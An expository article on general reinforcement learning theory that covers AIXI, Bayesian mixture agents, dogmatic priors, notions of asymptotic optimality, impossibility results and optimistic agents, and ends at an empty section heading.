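# Bayesian, optimistic and mentor-guided agents with guarantees in general reinforcement learning

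## The general reinforcement learning problem and what counts as success

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can, without knowing beforehand how its environment works. Most of the theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the complete state at every step and the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action. General reinforcement learning drops this assumption, so what happens next may depend on the whole past, the agent may see only part of the state, and some mistakes may be permanent.

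The best-known agent for this setting is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its serious flaw as an ideal is that it can stop exploring too early and never discover what it has missed. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that AIXI has no known non-trivial optimality property that is independent of the choice of prior. Later theorists have tried to build agents that provably do better. Their proofs ignore how much computation the agents need. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, stress that such agents are meant as models of rational behaviour, not as efficient algorithms.

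To prove that an agent does well, one first has to say what doing well means. In general environments that is surprisingly hard.

### Histories, policies and environments

At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the probability of each possible next action given the history, and a deterministic policy always puts probability 1 on a single action. An environment gives the probability of the next percept given the whole history and the latest action. The agent does not know the true environment μ, and ν denotes any candidate environment.

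The standard theory still assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and percepts. With discounting, these conditions guarantee that every environment has an optimal policy. The theory also places the agent outside its environment, so that the two affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike points out that this suits a chess program better than a robot, whose computer is part of the world.

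A small example shows what is lost without the usual assumptions. It simplifies an environment used in a proof in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). The agent has two buttons, up and down, and sees only its reward. Pressing up always gives a reward of 1/2. Pressing down gives 0 until the agent has pressed it ten times in a row, and from then on every press of down gives 1.

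The agent sees the same thing, a reward of 0, after pressing down three times as after pressing it ten times, but the next press gives a reward of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The latest percept and action do not determine what comes next, so the agent needs a memory and needs to know what to store in it. Adding a hidden state, here a counter, restores the Markov property, and Aslanides and colleagues set up the general problem in that form. But the agent does not know that the counter exists. In the worst case the only adequate state is the entire history, and then no state ever occurs twice. This is a problem for the usual algorithms, which, as Leike notes, typically rely on visiting every state many times.

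Random experiments do not help much either. An agent that mostly presses up but chooses a button at random one step in ten presses down with probability 0.05, so the chance that any given ten steps are all down is about one in ten trillion. To find the reward, the agent has to commit to a long plan that is unrewarding at first.

The agent can still return, since it can start its ten presses at any time. This changes if there is a deadline, so that down gives reward 0 forever unless the run is complete by step 100. An agent that reaches step 101 without having tried can never do better than 1/2. It is in a trap, a situation from which high reward is permanently out of reach, and it got there by repeating the action that had always given the most reward.

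### Value and the effective horizon

An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so the theory weights the reward at step k by a discount γₖ ≥ 0, with weights that add up to a finite total. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t onwards, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h that ends just before step t is

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …],

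where the expectation is over the futures that π and ν produce together from h. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step, so that values early and late in the agent's life are comparable. The optimal value V⋆(ν, h) is the highest value that any policy can reach in ν from h.

The effective horizon Hₜ(ε) is the smallest number of steps that contains all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Planning only that far ahead loses at most ε in value. Under geometric discounting, γₖ = γᵏ for a constant γ below 1, the effective horizon is constant. For ε = 0.05, it is 299 steps when γ = 0.99 and 29 steps when γ = 0.9. Under the discount γₖ = 1/k², it grows in proportion to t and is roughly 19t for the same ε, so the agent plans further ahead as t increases.

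The best policy can depend on the horizon. In the button example without the deadline, pressing down forever is worth γ¹⁰ at the start, because the first ten rewards are 0 and all the others are 1. For γ = 0.99 that is about 0.90, well above the 1/2 from pressing up. For γ = 0.9 it is about 0.35, so an agent that knew everything would keep pressing up.

### What an agent learns about the path it takes

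Suppose the agent begins with a countable environment class and gives each environment ν in it a positive prior weight w(ν), the weights adding up to 1. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h),

where ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the percepts in h, given the actions in h. After the history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h).

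An environment gains weight when it assigned the percepts a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight when it assigned them a lower one. The agent's choice of actions is not evidence for or against any environment.

If the true environment μ is in the class (the assumption of realizability), the mixture ξ learns to predict under any policy. When a policy π runs in μ, the forecasts of ξ and μ for what will happen if the agent keeps following π converge to each other with probability 1. This convergence, called merging, is uniform over all events, including those that concern the whole infinite future. It happens because the sum defining ξ contains μ, so ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h), and every event has at least w(μ) times as much probability under ξ as under μ. It also follows that, with probability 1, the posterior weight of μ does not tend to 0. Other environments lose their weight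 if their forecasts along the agent's path keep differing from those of μ. Because values lie between 0 and 1, two environments with nearly the same forecasts under π give π nearly the same value. Hence V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) tends to 0, which means that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value becomes accurate.

All of this concerns the path the agent takes. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) observe in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that when an agent learns to act optimally, its posterior need not settle on the true environment, only on environments indistinguishable from it.

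The button example shows this gap. Suppose the class contains two environments, one with the hidden reward (prior weight 0.01) and one in which down never gives a reward (prior weight 0.99). As long as the agent presses up, both environments correctly predict a reward of 1/2 with certainty. Their likelihoods are equal, so the posterior weights stay at 0.01 and 0.99. After a million steps the agent predicts its rewards perfectly but has learned nothing about what ten presses of down would do.

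This is the central difficulty of general reinforcement learning. To choose well, an agent must compare the value of what it does with the value of what it might do instead, and merging supplies only the first value. An agent that only maximises expected reward under ξ may never learn the second. According to Leike, given unlimited computation, learning to predict is a solved problem, while how to act optimally remains an open question. Exploration lets the agent learn the value of untried actions by taking them, but it sacrifices reward and can lead into traps.

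### Convergence, error counts and regret

Nobody can ask an agent to act optimally from the first step, since it does not yet know where it is. A natural retreat is to ask that it does so eventually. Let π be the agent's policy and let h be the history that π has actually produced in μ by step t. Write gₜ = V⋆(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) for the gap between the best value available from that history and the value the agent will get. Asymptotic optimality demands that gₜ vanish in every environment of the class, and there are three main ways to make this exact:

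- Strong: gₜ → 0 with probability 1.
- In mean: the expected value of gₜ tends to 0.
- Weak: the time average (g₁ + … + gₜ)/t tends to 0 with probability 1.

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean. Because gₜ is bounded and never negative, optimality in mean is equivalent to optimality in probability, which means that for every ε > 0, the probability of a gap larger than ε tends to 0. Neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other.

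A slot machine with two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, shows why. One agent pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These mistakes become so rare that the time average of the gap goes to 0, so the agent is weakly optimal. But under geometric discounting the gap is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps, and so is the expected gap, since nothing is random. The agent is therefore not optimal in mean. A second agent pulls the bad arm throughout the block of steps from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ with probability 1/n, independently for each block, and otherwise pulls the good arm. Its expected gap goes to 0, so it is optimal in mean. But the probabilities 1/n have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 the agent spends infinitely many blocks on the bad arm. At the end of each one, the time average of the gap is back near 1/2, so the agent is not weakly optimal.

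Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function that always gives the future some weight. Their proof uses buttons like those above. In the plain environment, a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long unbroken runs of down, because each such run would again put its value a fixed amount below the optimum. Let T be a step after which it makes no more of them, and consider a second environment that is identical except that a long enough run of down after T unlocks the reward of 1. The policy never makes that run, so it keeps collecting at most 1/2 where about 3/4 is available. Lattimore and Hutter also constructed a weakly optimal policy for geometric discounting, though it is not computable. For a discount whose effective horizon grows in proportion to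 t, they showed that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because each serious exploration takes up a constant fraction of the agent's life so far and the average gap to the optimum cannot shrink to zero.

A finite error bound limits how slowly an agent can learn, which none of the three notions does. Under such a bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap exceeds ε on at most C(ε, δ) steps, for some explicit function C. If one policy satisfies such a bound for every ε and δ, it is strongly optimal, because its errors larger than any given ε eventually stop. If the agent needs ε as an input, the bound guarantees only that its value ends up within ε of the optimum. Convergence alone yields no error bound, and Leike thinks concrete bounds are probably impossible for very large classes.

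The regret of π after m steps is the expected total undiscounted reward of the best policy for those m steps, minus that of π. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to 0 as m grows. For Markov decision processes in which every state can be reached from every other, there is a regret bound of order dS√(At), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the number of steps, and d the diameter, which measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. A trap makes d infinite, so the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

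Leike and colleagues showed that in-mean optimality implies sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable (roughly, if switching late to the optimal policy loses no value in the limit) and the discount is always positive, never increases, and has an effective horizon that grows more slowly than t. The converse is false, since the agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has only logarithmic regret but is not optimal in mean.

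### Heaven and hell

The recoverability condition is included because regret and asymptotic optimality use different benchmarks. Regret compares the agent with a policy that played well from the first step. The gap gₜ compares it with the best continuation of its own history, whatever state that history has left it in. Lattimore and Hutter noticed that, under this benchmark, an agent that steers itself into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because every policy does equally badly there.

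The standard example has two environments in which only the first action matters. In μ₁, action α leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, and β leads to hell, where it is 0 forever. In μ₂ the two actions are swapped. If a policy takes α first with probability p, its value is p in μ₁ and 1 − p in μ₂. These values add up to 1, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2, which a fair coin toss achieves. The regret after m steps is (1 − p)m in μ₁ and pm in μ₂, so in at least one environment it is at least m/2, which is linear in m.

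From the second step on, the agent in hell can only receive 0, so its gap is 0. Every policy therefore meets the other criteria in this class. It is strongly asymptotically optimal, and it satisfies a finite error bound with at most one error, even though that one error can lose all future reward.

More intelligence or a better exploration strategy would not have helped, because the agent gets evidence only after the choice, when it is no longer useful. A guarantee better than 1/2 requires either a class of environments that excludes such pairs or information from outside the agent's own experience. A mentor, which is a trusted policy that can choose the action for the agent, can provide such information.

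## The Bayesian mixture agent: where it learns and where it fails

The Bayes-optimal agent acts as if the mixture ξ were the true environment, and follows the policy with the highest value in it. After a history h, the value of a policy π in the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by the posterior:

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h).

The agent has no separate rule for exploration. It experiments only if the expected benefit of the information is at least as large as the expected loss of reward. In some environment classes, this is enough for the agent to learn optimal behaviour from any prior that gives every environment positive weight, but no prior is enough in the class of all computable environments.

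### The self-optimizing theorem

Some classes of environments are impossible for any agent to learn, so the most one can hope for is that the Bayes-optimal agent learns wherever learning is possible. Hutter proved a theorem of this kind in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). He calls a policy self-optimizing for a class if its value converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. Roughly, if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

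The proof is shortest for an agent that lives for m steps and does not discount. Let V(π, ν) be the expected average reward per step over those m steps, let V⋆(ν) be the highest such average that any policy can reach in ν, and let L(π, ν) = V⋆(ν) − V(π, ν) be the loss of π. The Bayes-optimal policy σ maximises the weighted average of V(π, ν) over the class. Since V⋆(ν) does not depend on the policy, σ also minimises the weighted average of the losses. For any competitor π, therefore,

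w(μ) · L(σ, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(σ, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(π, ν).

The left inequality holds because no loss is negative. So the loss of σ in μ is at most 1/w(μ) times the weighted average loss of π. If the loss of π tends to 0 in every environment as m grows, so does this average, and therefore so does the loss of σ in μ. For example, if the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent can lose up to 100 times as much as its competitor does on average, but its loss still tends to 0.

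This version compares a different agent for every lifespan m. For a single agent that lives forever and discounts its rewards, Hutter applies the same inequality at each step t, with posterior weights in place of prior weights. The factor becomes 1/w(μ | h), which stays finite in the limit because the posterior weight of the true environment does not tend to 0. But the condition on the class is more demanding. For each t there must be a policy πₜ that takes over at step t, and its value from then on must approach the optimal value as t grows, in every environment ν of the class, with ν-probability 1. The Bayes-optimal agent chooses the actions before step t. Since these are hard to characterise in advance, one usually has to prove the condition for every possible sequence of past actions.

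So some policy must be able to take over late from an agent that may have explored nothing, and still lose only a vanishing share of the remaining value. It is not enough that a policy could learn every environment by running its own experiments from the start.

Hutter's main application is to ergodic Markov decision processes, which he defines as those in which at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. With a lifespan of m steps, a simple competing agent acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that is optimal for the estimate. The random phase takes up a fraction m^(−1/3) of the lifespan. The estimation error after m^(2/3) steps is also of order m^(−1/3), so the total loss shrinks at that rate. Over a million steps, the agent acts at random for about ten thousand and loses about one per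 cent, up to a constant that depends on the environment.

With discounting, the replacement policy must run its random phase from step t onwards. The reward lost in this phase is negligible only if any fixed number of steps carries a vanishing share of the remaining discount weight. Hutter therefore requires that the weights have a finite sum and that γₜ₊₁/γₜ tends to 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without bound. The discount γₖ = 1/k² satisfies both conditions, but geometric discounting fails the second because its ratio is always γ < 1. With a suitable discount and any countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes, the value of the Bayes-optimal agent converges to the optimum with probability 1.

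### Environments that forgive quickly

Ergodic Markov decision processes are still a narrow class. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006), Ryabko and Hutter looked for a condition defined without reference to states, and they extended the results in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008). They measure success by undiscounted long-run average reward.

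Their condition, value-stability, concerns how fast an agent can make up for its mistakes. Suppose one agent acts badly for k steps and then learns the true environment, while another acts optimally from the beginning. In a value-stable environment, the first agent can from then on collect as much reward as the second, except for a total loss that is small compared with k.

To make this exact, suppose that some policy attains a long-run average reward V⋆(ν) with probability 1 and that no policy exceeds it. The environment ν is value-stable if there are reference rewards, which one can think of as the expected rewards of an optimal agent, with long-run average V⋆(ν), and two functions d and φ with the following property. After any history, at any step k, there is a policy such that

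P(shortfall over the next n steps > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε),

where the shortfall is the reference total minus the policy's own total. The function d(k, ε) must grow more slowly than k, and φ(n, ε) must have a finite sum over n. Neither may depend on what happened in the history, only on its length.

For any countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a policy that attains the best long-run average reward in every one of them. When the environments are deterministic, the policy's working hypothesis is the first environment on its list that agrees with the history. The policy acts on this hypothesis until its average reward is close to the best average possible under it. Then it picks an environment where a higher average is possible and acts optimally for that one for a while. If the higher reward fails to appear, it discards the environment it was testing. If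 the higher reward keeps appearing, it discards the working hypothesis, under which such rewards are impossible. Eventually the true environment, or one that the agent cannot tell apart from it, becomes the working hypothesis for good. The experiments go on forever, but each one loses little reward compared with the time before it. The proof needs d(k, ε) to grow more slowly than k to establish this. In stochastic environments no single observation refutes a hypothesis, so the policy discards ν when the ratio ν(h)/ξ(h) falls below a threshold, which it lowers over time.

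Finite ergodic Markov decision processes are value-stable, and so are prediction tasks in which the agent's actions do not influence what it observes. Ryabko and Hutter also describe an infinite row of slot machines, numbered from 0, where the agent can play the current machine, move up by one, or move down. If moving down always returns the agent to machine 0, the environment is value-stable despite having infinitely many states. But if each move down covers only one machine, and only machine 0 pays, an agent that has gone up k machines needs k moves to get back, so it can recover, but too slowly for the environment to be value-stable.

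Without the speed requirement, a self-optimizing policy may not exist. Let action a always pay 1. In the environment ν₀, action b always pays 0. In νₛ, action b starts to pay 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has taken a in total, if it has taken a at least s times. A policy that succeeds in every νₛ must keep taking b in runs longer than the total number of times it has taken a. In ν₀, each of these runs leaves its average reward at 1/2 or below, whereas always taking a would give 1. No policy is therefore self-optimizing for this class, in which an agent can always recover but may need about k steps to do so.

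However, value-stability is not necessary. Without ν₀, the same class does have a self-optimizing policy, even though none of its members is value-stable. The theorem also does not extend to all uncountable classes. If the task is to predict an arbitrary deterministic sequence, then for every policy there is a sequence on which it errs at every step.

When the agent can recover only slowly, Ryabko and Hutter still obtain a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often. When it cannot recover at all, they compare its average reward with the average still attainable after the worst possible history. In the heaven-and-hell example that average is 0, so the guarantee is trivial.

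None of this directly concerns a Bayesian agent that discounts future reward. Ryabko and Hutter note that the limits of average and discounted value coincide under quite general conditions, but there are exceptions. Under geometric discounting, an agent that pulls a bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a perfect long-run average, yet its discounted value has no limit. Switching from average to discounted reward matters a great deal for an agent that weighs how much reward it would give up by each experiment.

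### The arm that is never worth trying

Arm A of a slot machine always pays 0.5. Arm B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives probability 0.05 to the first possibility. The discount is geometric with γ = 0.9.

If the agent sticks to arm A, the value is 0.5. If it tries arm B, there are two possibilities. With probability 0.05, it receives 1 forever, which is worth 1. With probability 0.95, it receives 0 once and then returns to arm A, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying B is therefore worth

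0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775,

which is less than 0.5. Waiting does not help, because arm A pays the same in both environments and the probabilities stay at 0.05 and 0.95. The agent faces the same calculation at every step and never tries arm B. If B is in fact the good arm, the agent earns half of what it could, forever.

For a general γ and a prior probability p that B is good, trying B is worth p + (1 − p)γ/2. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when

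p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

The threshold is about 0.091 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.0099 for γ = 0.99, so a more patient agent with the same prior of 0.05 would try arm B at once. But for any fixed γ below 1, some positive priors are below the threshold.

This does not contradict the self-optimizing theorem. A policy that tries arm B at the first step has nothing left to learn and is optimal afterwards. But a policy that takes over at step t from an agent that has only pulled arm A must try B itself, and if B is bad, it always loses 10 per cent of the best value still attainable (0.05 out of 0.5). This loss does not shrink as t grows, so the theorem's condition fails.

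With the discount γₖ = 1/k², the same trial at step t uses up about 1/t of the remaining weight. This share shrinks over time, so the trial eventually becomes worth making even for a tiny p. With p = 0.05, the agent first pulls arm B at step 37. Before then, trying B one step later is always better than trying it now, because the loss from a failure is still falling quickly.

### All computable environments

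In the two-arm example, a slightly higher prior on the good arm would have solved the problem. But according to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no fixed prior makes a Bayesian agent weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. This refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI, which uses a universal prior, is weakly asymptotically optimal in that class. They describe the key step as showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

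A much smaller class is enough to show how an agent can stop exploring too early under every prior. Arm A again always gives reward 1/2. In environment ν₀, arm B always gives reward 0. In environment νₙ, for each n ≥ 1, arm B gives reward 0 before step n and 1 from step n onwards. The agent assigns positive weight to each environment and discounts future rewards geometrically.

Suppose ν₀ is the true environment. Whenever the agent pulls arm B at step s and gets 0, it rules out every νₙ with n ≤ s. If it pulled B infinitely often, the total posterior weight of the environments in which B ever gives a positive reward would tend to 0. But once that weight is below (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), pulling B is no longer worthwhile, so the agent pulls B for the last time at some step s.

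Suppose the true environment is νₙ for some n > s. The agent sees the same rewards as in ν₀, so it acts the same way and never pulls B again. From step n onwards it earns 1/2 where 1 is available, and its time-averaged gap to the optimum tends to 1/2. A different prior would change s, but there would always be such a step. The difficulty comes from the Bayesian calculation, since a simple policy that tries arm B at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stays with it once it gives a reward, is weakly optimal in this class.

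### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that stops exploring too early can perform almost arbitrarily badly. For nearly any computable policy, however foolish, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy.

Let π be a computable policy and ξ an ordinary universal mixture. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. Since π is computable, a program can detect the departure, so ν belongs to the class. A new prior puts weight 0.95 on ν and spreads the remaining 0.05 over the environments in ξ, in their old proportions. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so the new prior is still universal.

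While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give identical forecasts, so the weights remain 0.95 and 0.05. If the agent departs from π, it expects a value of 0 with probability 0.95 and at most 1 with probability 0.05, so departing has an expected value of at most 0.05. If following π has an expected value of 0.1, the agent follows π. It makes the same calculation at the next step, and it could only learn that departing does not lead to a value of 0 by departing.

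In general, Leike and Hutter choose any ε > 0 and give ν and ξ the relative weights 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Departing from π is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is below ε. As long as the agent has followed π so far and π's value in the mixture ξ is still above ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one. The agent can therefore depart only once it expects a value of at most ε from π. They call this prior dogmatic because the threat of hell keeps the agent following π, however arbitrary π is.

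Under a dogmatic prior, the true environment is still in the class, and the agent still learns to predict its own rewards. But it can fail to learn what would happen if it acted differently. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI with such a prior can end up predicting only every third bit correctly, while coin flips would get half of them right. In a Markov decision process, it can stay in any loop that gives some reward. But an agent with a one-step horizon predicts well under any universal prior, because an eternity in hell after that step does not affect its choices. And a class that contains only ergodic Markov decision processes has no hell, so Hutter's theorem still applies if the effective horizon is unbounded.

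Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic prior unnatural, but it is difficult to find a principle that excludes it. A universal prior usually comes from a universal Turing machine, which can run every program, and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. In sequence prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters, since it changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but for AIXI it can determine how the agent acts throughout its life. For ε = 0.05, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run any program for the original machine with 5 extra bits. Requiring the chosen machine and a reference machine to be easy to simulate on each other would make the result depend on the choice of reference machine.

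Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which an AIXI agent that cares about only the first m steps has no preferences. Each program begins with m random bits, which determine at which steps the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions before passing them on. Since the bits are uniformly random, the actions that reach the environment are uniformly random too, whatever the agent does. Its expected rewards therefore do not depend on its behaviour, so every policy is optimal. The machine has to be designed for a particular m and has no programs of m bits or fewer, so this case is even more artificial than the dogmatic prior.

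### Optimality for everyone

Before these results, AIXI seemed to have two optimality properties that hold in general. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average value than the Bayes-optimal policy, which by definition has the highest.

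Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that a policy π′ were at least as good as π in every environment and better in some. Then there is a history h that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π chooses and 0 forever otherwise. Here π does better than π′, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it needs only the finite history h and one action. It also has finitely many hidden states, so every policy would still be Pareto optimal if the class were restricted to environments of that kind.

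The other property does single out the Bayes-optimal agent, but only relative to a prior. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of a policy by its average performance over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

This score is the value of π in the mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same prior. This is equivalent to Hutter's "balanced" Pareto optimality, which means that no policy, compared with AIXI, can gain more in some environments than it loses in others when gains and losses are weighted by the prior.

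If AIXI's prior differs from the measure's, the ranking can reverse. With a dogmatic prior for a very bad policy, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. Changing the measure instead of AIXI can have a similar effect. Suppose the measure gives weight 1 − ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. Conversely, every computable policy, including one that always does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum under some universal prior.

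Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They argue that this is because a discounting Bayesian has to start exploiting early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. If it then explores too little, the prior's biases persist.

### Limits on every agent

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

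Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, for any discount function. For each computable policy π, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent's action differs from the one π would take, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is. In it, π receives 0 at every step, while an agent that always chose a different action from π would receive 1. The argument does not apply to incomputable policies, because the environment built from one would usually be incomputable too, and so outside the class.

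Their result for far-sighted agents uses the discount γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), for which the remaining weight at step t is exactly 1/t. An agent of age t thus places half of the remaining weight on the next t steps. Let the button up always pay 1/2 and down always pay 1/4. If a policy presses down without interruption from step t to step 2t, the time average of its gap at the end of this run is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such runs. Now change the environment so that a run of this kind, if it begins late enough, unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press of down. The policy never finds out and continues to get at most 1/2. Pressing down from now on would be worth at least

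1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8,

so the gap is at least 1/8 at every step from some point on. Under geometric discounting this construction fails. The agent cares about a fixed number of steps ahead, and an exploration of that length takes up an ever smaller part of its life.

Lattimore and Hutter give several reasons why this result need not discourage work on better agents. The environment in the computability proof is about as complex as the policy it is designed to make fail, and it has no other purpose. Most of the world is not adversarial in this way, although an environment that contains other learning agents could lead to an arms race in complexity. A program with access to true random numbers might also escape the argument, since no environment can compute its next action in advance. They thought it unlikely that such a program could be weakly optimal for all computable environments,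 but their own weakly optimal policy becomes computable with random numbers if a program can list the environments in the class, as it can for finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. In practice, people also usually care more about what an agent does soon than about what it does in the limit.

Leike instead relaxes the computability requirement and gives a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that, unlike AIXI, is limit computable. This means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses at the agent's next action that eventually settles on the right one, though the program never indicates when it has settled.

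### Is it wrong to refuse?

A Bayesian can argue that an agent was right never to try a better arm, which has so far counted as a failure. In the two-arm example, the agent believes that one in twenty arms of this kind is good. If that belief is accurate, an agent that tries arm B in twenty such problems can expect to gain 0.5 in value once and lose 0.05 nineteen times, which leaves it worse off by an average of 0.0225 per problem than an agent that stays with arm A. No policy has a higher expected value under the prior than the Bayes-optimal one. An agent that insists on trying B gives up expected value for a guarantee about an environment that it considers improbable.

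The objection is stronger if the experiment is dangerous. Suppose that arm B leads to heaven with probability 0.05 and to hell with probability 0.95, while arm A still gives a reward of 0.5. Trying B is now worth only 0.05, however patient the agent is. Yet an asymptotically optimal agent has to try B eventually, because otherwise it would remain suboptimal forever in the environment where B leads to heaven. It will probably end up in hell, where its gap to the optimum is 0. Refusing to try B seems more sensible, but it violates asymptotic optimality.

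Leike and Hutter likewise doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, since an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap. They add that BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that adds extra exploration to the Bayesian one, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

But this defence is only as good as the prior. If the 0.05 comes from experience with similar arms, it is a good reason to avoid arm B, but it is much harder to see why the agent should give up half of its possible reward because of the length of a program on an arbitrarily chosen machine. The same defence also covers the dogmatic agent, which maximises expected value given its belief, even though no experience will ever correct that belief as long as its policy keeps yielding a little reward. A guarantee that holds in each environment separately, whatever the prior, requires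 an agent that sometimes experiments even when doing so lowers its expected value under its Bayesian beliefs.

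## Optimistic agents for finite and compact classes

A Bayes-optimal agent can leave a good arm untried because it averages over its hypotheses, so a likely small loss can outweigh an unlikely large gain. An optimistic agent instead acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence still allows, regardless of its prior probability. In the two-arm example, where arm A always gives a reward of 0.5 and arm B either always gives 1 or always gives 0, the optimistic agent pulls B first. If the reward is 0, it switches to A permanently, having lost only 0.5.

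Researchers had long used optimism to make agents explore in Markov decision processes. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, showed that optimism leads to asymptotic optimality in any finite class of environments, without assuming that the environments are Markov or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Following the best case until it fails

Let M be a finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true environment μ. The agent works as follows:

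1. Among all policies and all environments still in the class, find the pair (π\*, ν\*) with the highest value from the current history.
2. Follow π\*, and after every step delete each environment that predicted a different percept.
3. When a percept contradicts ν\* itself, go back to the first step.

From some finite step T onwards, the value of this agent equals the optimal value V⋆(μ, h) exactly. To see why, note that a finite class allows only finitely many deletions, and let T be a step after the last one. From then on, nothing contradicts ν\*, so the agent receives exactly the rewards that ν\* predicts, and π\* has the same value in μ as in ν\*. The agent never deletes μ, and it chose ν\* because no remaining environment offered a higher value. Therefore

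V(π\*, μ, h) = V(π\*, ν\*, h) ≥ V⋆(μ, h),

and since no policy can exceed V⋆(μ, h), the two sides are equal.

The hypothesis ν\* may still be false. Suppose that arm A gives a reward of 0.5 in the true environment μ but 0.7 in ν\*, and that arm B gives 1 in both. The agent pulls B forever and never discovers its error about A, but it loses no reward as a result. If it were missing something better than B, the value of μ would be higher than that of ν\*, and the agent would not have settled on ν\*.

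The proof assumes that ν\* still has the highest value at late steps, although the agent may have chosen it much earlier. Suppose that the agent chose (π\*, ν\*) at some step, and that k steps later another pair (π′, ν′) has a higher value. Both environments have correctly predicted every percept in between, so they agree on the discounted reward C for those k steps. The unnormalised value of π\* in ν\* at the time of the choice was C + γᵏ · V(π\*, ν\*, h), where h is the later history. A policy that follows π\* for k steps and then switches to π′ would have had the higher value C + γᵏ · V(π′, ν′, h) in ν′, so the agent would have chosen ν′ instead of ν\*, which contradicts the supposition.

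This step needs a time-consistent discount, such as geometric discounting, under which the agent's ranking of future plans doesn't change merely because time passes. An agent that restarted the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on at each step would prefer a reward of 1 in eleven steps to a reward of 1/2 in ten, but nine steps later it would prefer the 1/2. It could therefore find that ν\* no longer offers the best value even though nothing has contradicted ν\*.

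Sunehag and Hutter call their agent conservative because it keeps its hypothesis for as long as possible. A liberal version chooses again at every step and may switch between hypotheses that tie for the highest value. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) proves that this version also ends up acting optimally.

### A bound on the number of errors

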